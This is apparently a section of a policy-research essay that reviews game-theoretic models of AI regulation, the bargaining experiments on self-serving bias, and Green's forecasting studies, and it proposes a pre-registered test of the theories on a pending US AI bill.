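The payoffs in the paper show that commentators can replace regulators by investigating developers, or discipline regulators by investigating them instead. Suppose selling a product brings a developer 10 and making it safe costs 3, while a regulator gets 5 when people adopt the product and pays 2 to enforce the rules. If commentators investigate developers, and users follow their advice, a safe developer earns 7 and an unsafe one earns nothing. Developers then have good reason to be safe, but the regulator gets 3 if it enforces the rules and 5 if it doesn't. If commentators investigate regulators instead, the regulator gets 3 if it enforces the rules and nothing if it doesn't. Developers then make safe products only if the penalty for an unsafe one is more than 3.

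Balabanova and colleagues also gave the four roles to language models, using GPT-4o in some runs and Mistral Large in others. Each game lasted one round, and the players couldn't communicate. The same model played all four roles in each game, so this was a poor setting for studying officials and engineers who have learned different things. Many of the same researchers wrote two related papers, *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) and *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), so the three papers shouldn't count as independent support for this approach.

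*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyzes a scenario in which one company builds a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety requirement can lead the first company to do only the minimum, even when it would have made a safer model without the rule. For instance, a developer that would have chosen a safety level of 60 might drop to 50 if the law requires only 50. A regulator that fears this might want a stricter trigger even if it thinks the developer's current practice is fine and agrees with the developer on all the facts.

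*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) comes closer to modeling a regulator that doesn't know what it is facing. The provider knows its own type and decides whether to enter the market, and the paper describes the regulator's requirements with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Under some requirements, providers can get around the rule by combining different kinds of evidence, and the regulator can't prevent this without denying a license to a provider that complies. A set of probabilities can represent a regulator's uncertainty, but it isn't the same as two sides with different priors.

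The table shows what the players know in these models and in two others. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) studies a rule on what counts as an open model, and *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) studies audits that check whether a company has removed people's data from a model.

| Model | What the players know | Can regulator and developer start from different beliefs? |
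|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The leader can predict the follower's best reply | No |
| Balabanova and colleagues, evolutionary version | Nothing in advance; successful strategies spread | No, since they hold no beliefs about danger |
| *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* | Companies know the rule and each other's payoffs | No, since the rule is fixed before they choose |
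| *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* | The provider knows its own type | Only in the sense that the regulator is less certain |
| *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* | The regulator publishes a threshold, then two developers bargain over revenue | No, since the regulator doesn't bargain |
| *Governing AI Forgetting* | The auditor knows the relevant facts about the model, but neither side sees the other's action | No |

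A search of recent preprints found no hypergame of AI regulation and no game in which a regulator and a developer have different priors, though one may exist in a journal or book. *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations* (2026) describes this kind of disagreement. In its account of the debates over the EU AI Act, people who shared the same benchmarks, reports and forecasts drew opposite conclusions, because some focused on worst cases and irreversible harm while others focused on the most likely outcomes and missed opportunities. But the paper presents a theory of inference and does not model bargaining. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, found few attempts to quantify the effects of AI regulation and noted that existing models mostly concern winner-takes-all races.

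Even a small difference in beliefs would change what the leader-follower model predicts. Suppose officials want the longest voluntary review the developer will accept, and each day of review costs the developer $5 million. A review of any length would prevent a possible $1 billion loss to the developer. Officials put the chance of that loss at 10 percent and assume the developer does too, so they think the review is worth $100 million to the company and ask for 20 days. The developer puts the chance at 2 percent, which makes the review worth $20 million, or four days. It declines, so no review takes place, although it would have accepted four days.

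## How well such models predict negotiations

In both hypergames and the theory of optimism, two sides can forecast different results from the same evidence. Experimenters can test this assumption by giving people identical files and varying only the side each person is on.

### One file, two sides

In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 98 business students negotiate a lawsuit in pairs. One played a plaintiff who wanted $100,000 after a collision between a car and a motorcycle, and the other played the defendant. Each read the same 27-page file and knew the other had too. A judge had read the file and decided on an award, which would apply if the pair didn't settle within 30 minutes. Every five minutes without a deal cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, and the students' results counted toward their grades.

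Before bargaining, each student guessed the judge's award and earned a reward for coming close. In the 26 pairs who then negotiated without further preparation, the plaintiff's guess was on average $21,783 higher than the defendant's, and 35 percent of the pairs failed to settle. In the other 23 pairs, both students first had to list the weaknesses of their own case. Their guesses differed by $4,676 on average, and one pair (4 percent) failed to settle.

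Optimism explains these failures better than private information, which can't easily explain them because both sides had the same file and knew it. Across all 49 pairs, the gap between the two sides' guesses averaged $6,562 in the pairs that settled and $41,800 in those that didn't.

But the simplest optimism condition, that a deal exists if the gap between the forecasts is smaller than the costs the two sides would save by settling, doesn't quite fit. Failing to settle cost a pair at least $50,000 in fees, so the average failing pair still had room for a deal at the start. By the ten-minute mark, the remaining fees had fallen below $41,800, which left no room. Something other than the gap must have delayed many of these pairs at first. Perhaps each student hoped to persuade the other, as in Yildiz's model of waiting to persuade, or held out for a settlement that seemed fair.

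Warning people about the bias didn't help in an earlier study that Babcock and colleagues describe. They expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Having students list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. However, the instructions also told them that disputants often overlook such weaknesses, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

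The evidence that a person's role affects settlement is weaker than it looks from these numbers. *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), by the same three researchers and Colin Camerer, varied when people learned which side they were on. Those who knew before reading the file settled less often than those who found out afterward. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. They called the replication a success, partly because people's tendency to give more weight to arguments for their own side accounted for the whole effect. That seems generous, since their own Bayesian analysis mostly supported there being no effect.

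The effect of roles on beliefs is better established. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, Spamann (2020) used a class exercise in which 391 law students argued a real insider-trading case in groups of three. Students were randomly assigned to represent the government, represent the defendant or act as the judge. More than half of the government's lawyers then predicted that the government would win, compared with less than a fifth of the defendant's lawyers. The share among judges was in between. Most students had known their role for 40 minutes or less.

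In two of the semesters, half of the students also saw a reminder to answer as a "neutral, sober observer", which had no detectable effect. Spamann used only one case, but his design avoids a problem with surveys of real officials and engineers. Because people choose their careers, we can't tell from a survey whether a job changed someone's beliefs or attracted someone who already held them.

Experience doesn't seem to remove self-serving bias. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), the only people who were too optimistic were those playing roles in which they had extensive experience. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study in which negotiators for Pennsylvania teachers' unions and school boards also had self-serving ideas of what was fair.

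Biased ideas of fairness can also prolong a dispute. In Thompson and Loewenstein's *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (1992), people bargained under the threat of a costly strike. The strikes lasted longer when the two sides' ideas of fairness were more biased.

If these results carry over to frontier AI, a regulator and a developer could disagree more after reading the same evaluation of a model than two outsiders would. Sharing the test results wouldn't necessarily bring them closer to agreement, but asking each side to write down the weakest part of its own case might help.

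### Game theorists against students

Laboratory disputes are artificial, so it matters whether anyone can forecast real ones. In *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, Kesten Green compared three groups of forecasters on eight conflicts. Game theorists drew on their expertise, and some students used only their own judgment. Other students acted out the parties' roles, and the decision they reached became the forecast.

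| Forecasters | Number of forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 23 game theorists | 102 | 31 percent |
| Students using their own judgment | 357 | 32 percent |
| Students acting out the roles | 105 | 62 percent |

The theorists had done better in an earlier round with six conflicts, getting 37 percent right, compared with 28 percent for unaided judgment and 64 percent for role-playing. Green added three conflicts of the types game theorists preferred, in case the first six had put them at a disadvantage. They did better on those, but overall they were still no more accurate than the students. According to the published version, *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, theorists with more experience were no more accurate, and neither were those who spent longer on the task.

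*Assessing Game Theory* (2002), a commentary, argued that the biases in the first study's design had favored game theory. In conflicts where people in opposing roles interacted, the game theorists predicted correctly 28 percent of the time, no better than chance, while the role-players were right 61 percent of the time. *Role Play Works* reports that students using their own judgment did about as well as the theorists, at 27 percent, on the five conflicts of this kind.

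The comparison covers only eight conflicts, and if most of the theorists misread the same dispute, one mistake counts as a dozen wrong forecasts. The commentary found that role-playing consistently did better across the situations, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Role-playing also uses more people per forecast. In the first round, 933 participants produced 158 forecasts, or about six people for each one, so some of the advantage may come from having several people think about the problem together.

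Green's study also scored game theorists who could each apply any theory they liked, so it can't show whether a hypergame would have predicted better than a Bayesian game. In related research on experts, confidence did not identify the better forecasts. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28 percent of the time, while 35 low-confidence ones were right 41 percent. With so few forecasts, the difference could easily be due to chance.

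The bargaining experiments suggest one reason why role-playing works. Spamann's students took on their side's bias in well under an hour, but a theorist who only reads about a dispute may never acquire it. Green's role-players may have been more accurate because they made the same mistakes as the real parties. If so, it makes sense for a model to give each side its own view of the game, but the model will forecast well only if the analyst describes those views accurately.

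Language models could act out roles much more cheaply than students. Trencsenyi and colleagues mention research on whether language-model agents reason like people in guessing games, and on detecting coalitions through tasks in natural language, but neither project forecasts a real negotiation. Testing language models on Green's conflicts would be risky because their training data may include the outcomes. Testing them on an ongoing dispute would avoid that problem.

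### Hypergames after the event

Bennett and Dando published their hypergame of the fall of France in 1979, almost forty years after the German army came through the Ardennes. Trencsenyi reconstructs it with the payoffs below. Germany's payoff comes first in each cell, and the game is zero-sum.

| | France reinforces the Maginot Line | France reinforces the north | France counterattacks in the Ardennes |
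|---|---|---|---|
| Germany attacks the Maginot Line | 1, 4 | 2, 3 | 2, 3 |
| Germany attacks in the north | 4, 1 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 |
| Germany attacks through the Ardennes | 3, 2 | 5, 0 | 2, 3 |

The French saw only the four cells at the top left. In those cells Germany always does better by attacking in the north, so sending reinforcements there made sense.

The two pictures don't explain the German decision. In the full table, the only equilibrium in which neither side acts at random has Germany attacking in the north while France stands ready to counterattack in the Ardennes. An analyst in early 1940 who had drawn both pictures correctly could therefore have predicted the wrong attack. The Ardennes becomes Germany's best choice only if Germany expects France to reinforce the north, because Germany then gets 5 there instead of 3. Bennett and Dando account for that expectation with an assumption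 about German intelligence. The assumption may well be right, but they made it knowing how the campaign had ended.

The 2025 review of hypergame research by Trencsenyi and colleagues does not show that later studies did better. They started with 380 search results and removed duplicates, surveys, papers in other languages and papers that didn't really use the theory, which left 123. They then excluded 74 in which only an outside analyst used hypergames or the hypergames didn't affect what an agent did. Of the 49 they kept, 22 were theoretical, 12 reported experiments in controlled settings, and 15 tested working systems in realistic simulations.

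The review does not count how many papers predicted a real dispute in advance. Negotiation is not among its six areas of application, the largest of which is cybersecurity. The review describes the early applications as entirely hypothetical or retrospective. It also mentions that Bennett and others used the theory in 1981 during a shipping crisis, but does not report whether their analysis proved right. Some of the 74 excluded papers may concern real conflicts, and these could include a successful advance prediction.

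### Five explanations and three records

Each explanation of the disputes over triggers implies a different pattern. If the cause is misperception, the parties should be surprised and then quickly change course. If it is optimism, they should delay agreement until a decisive test or vote is close or over. If private information was the obstacle, access to it should have brought agreement. If the parties' interests conflict, the dispute should continue even after they share evidence, but ease when the terms change. If the cause is politics, positions should shift after elections, vetoes or pressure from allies.

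In the table, "hindsight" means that the model's fit depends on what people later said they had believed, or on an event that a rival theory explains equally well.

| Explanation | Washington, 2026 | California, 2024–25 | Brussels, code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misperception | Fits the Fable 5 suspension (hindsight) | Poor fit; the letters show little surprise | No record of what either side expected |
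| Optimism | Fits the wait for the November elections (hindsight) | Fits the late-August amendments (hindsight) | No evidence |
| Private information | Mixed; the government tested Fable 5 before the dispute as well as before the settlement | Poor fit; positions moved without new test results | No evidence |
| Plain interests | Fits the cut from 90 days to 30 (hindsight) | Fits; Anthropic named its terms beforehand | Fits the narrower duty of outside evaluation (hindsight) |
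| Politics | Fits the postponed signing and the bill revised after the elections (hindsight) | Fits the growing opposition to a milder bill (hindsight) | No dated event to test it against |

Only one of the fits in the table doesn't depend on hindsight. Anthropic listed its terms for supporting SB 1047 four weeks before it gave the amended bill a lukewarm endorsement. Anyone who took the list at face value could have predicted that amendments would soften the company's position.

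The Fable 5 suspension is the best evidence for the misperception explanation, because the two sides seem to have misread each other and then settled after 18 days. But Anthropic also made concessions, as the interests explanation predicts. CAISI's testing of the new safeguards is consistent with the private information explanation, although testing the old ones before the launch hadn't prevented the dispute.

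The theory of misperception doesn't define a "quick" revision, so someone who favors it could count a settlement after 18 days as quick, and probably one after 60. A slow settlement wouldn't clearly refute the theory either, because two sides that both learn correctly can clash again in the third round of the repeated insist-or-relent game.

Politics and optimism are just as hard to separate in the federal bills. Representative Trahan was reportedly reworking the FRONTIER Act in November, after her party had won the House. She may have waited because she was optimistic about the election, or she may have changed the bill because her party now had more power. The two sponsors' forecasts of the election might have shown which explanation was right, but nobody published them.

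Explanations based on plain interests do best in the table, partly because the standard is easy to meet. A disagreement that persists counts in their favor, and governments and developers have rarely shared all their evidence, so there have been few chances to see whether sharing it would end the disagreement. The Brussels column contains little evidence because it rests on one clause, and the companies' objection to that clause was about authority, which testing an AI model would not resolve.

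David Sacks's reported warning that a voluntary framework might become mandatory was also on record before the Fable 5 suspension. It fits none of the five explanations well and is better evidence of distrust, the fear that the other side won't keep to a deal.

### Drawing a game to fit the result

The main objection to hypergames is that an analyst who already knows how a dispute ended can always construct perceived games that produce that outcome. Trencsenyi's solver found 16 hypergames that explained the same act of cooperation. In the insist-or-relent game, an analyst has a lot of freedom even when some of the facts are fixed.

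An analyst who knows how the regulator and the developer each rank the four possible results has to guess only what each believes about the other's ranking. Each belief could be any of 24 rankings, so there are 24 × 24 = 576 possible hypergames. Insisting makes sense for the regulator if it believes that the developer would comply under pressure, which is true of 12 of the 24 rankings. Relenting makes sense if it believes that the developer would hold out when it can, which is also true of 12 rankings, including some of the first 12. The developer's two choices work the same way.

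Each of the four possible results, including a clash, has 144 (12 × 12) hypergames that explain it. An analyst who finds one of these after a clash has learned almost nothing, because the search would have succeeded just as easily after a peaceful review. The same applies to the rival theories whenever the analyst can choose the players' priors or secrets after the event.

Defenders of hypergames can reply that researchers don't have to guess how each side sees the game. They can ask both sides and record the answers before the outcome is known. If the regulator states how it thinks the developer ranks the four outcomes, and the developer does the same for the regulator, only one of the 576 possible hypergames remains.

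A hypergame may still allow more than one result. If both sides see the true insist-or-relent game, each side's two actions both appear in an equilibrium, so the model rules out none of the four combinations. To get a forecast that can be tested, the researcher also has to ask each side how likely the other is to give way. With the payoffs used earlier, a regulator that answers 70 percent should insist and one that answers 30 percent should relent.

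Babcock and colleagues had already shown that recording beliefs first can work. The guesses they collected from students before bargaining distinguished most of the pairs who settled from those who didn't. But unlike the students, who had a reason to answer honestly, a company's lawyer who expects to lose in court has a reason to say otherwise, at least if the regulator might see the answer.

### An advance test on a pending bill

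The American AI Security Act would be a good subject because its text already sets out issues the parties can disagree about, such as the length of the review and the NSA's power over deployment. If the bill expires with this Congress in January, researchers could begin the day its sponsors reintroduce it.

Anyone testing such models would start by choosing about ten questions, each with a fixed list of answers and a closing date. For example, will the bill still let a developer deploy after a missed deadline when a committee first votes on it? Will the longest possible review be under 60 days, exactly 60, or more? Will the trigger be compute, a test score or an official's judgment? Which of the largest developers will have endorsed the bill? Every list would need to include "no committee vote" as an answer, because many bills never get one.

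Next, the researchers would separately interview the sponsors' aides, officials at the Commerce Department and the NSA, and policy staff at the developers. Each person would rank the possible results by their own side's preferences, then by what they think the other side prefers. They would also estimate the chances that the other side gives way, that the bill passes, and that a government test finds dangerous abilities in the next major model. A university could seal the answers until the closing date, so that nobody could use them in the negotiation, and reward the most accurate forecasts.

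The researchers would also have to fix, before opening the answers, how each theory turns them into a forecast. Suppose the aides think there is an 80 percent chance that developers will accept mandatory review if Congress insists, while the developers think there is a 70 percent chance that Congress will settle for a voluntary one. The forecasts might then be:

- *Misperception:* a public clash at the first hearing, and a change in someone's position within 60 days.
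- *Optimism:* no deal until the last two weeks before a decisive vote, provided the two sides' chances of winning that vote add up to enough above 100 percent to outweigh the cost of waiting.
- *Private information:* movement within a month of the NSA sharing test results with the developers, even if the bill's text stays the same.
- *Plain interests:* new endorsements only after the text changes, with none after test results alone.
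- *Politics:* movement within a month of a change in the House leadership or the White House's position, with no new text or test results.

The 60-day and one-month periods are arbitrary, but writing them down stops anyone from extending them later. Two theories could make the same forecast on some questions, and researchers couldn't use those questions to judge which theory is better.

Green's results show which forecasting methods the theories would have to outperform. Students could act out the committee's negotiations, other people could forecast without help, and experts could work methodically from similar past disputes, a method that was right 45 percent of the time in related research. The comparison could also include language models whose training ended before the bill appeared. It should include a very simple rule too, such as "the text stays as it is and no committee votes", because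 a theory that can't outperform that rule isn't much use to a negotiator.

The researchers could evaluate probability forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent for something that happens scores 0.3², or 0.09, while a forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Confident forecasts that turn out wrong score worst.

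Ten independent questions could be enough to detect a large advantage. Someone with a 28 percent chance of getting each one right, like the game theorists in Green's interactive conflicts, would get six or more right only about 3 percent of the time. But clauses in one bill tend to change together, so the researchers would also need questions about other bills. The FRONTIER Act and a state bill on outside audits would be sensible choices.

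The interviews could affect the result. When Babcock and colleagues made students list the weaknesses of their own case, far more of them settled. Asking an aide and a lobbyist for the same list might therefore help the bill pass and invalidate the test. Interviewers should ask what each person expects, but not ask about the weaknesses of their case.

Researchers could first run a cheaper experiment. They could give people with no stake in a frontier model the same test results for it, randomly assign each person to the regulator's or the developer's side, and ask them to predict whether an outside panel would judge the model to be over a threshold. If the two groups gave different answers, as Spamann's law students did, some of the disagreement between real regulators and developers could come from their jobs alone. Participants could then negotiate over a review in pairs, one from each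 side, with half of the pairs first listing the weaknesses in their own side's case. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the share of failed negotiations from 35 to 20 percent, the researchers would need roughly 140 pairs in each half, about six times as many as in the 1997 study.
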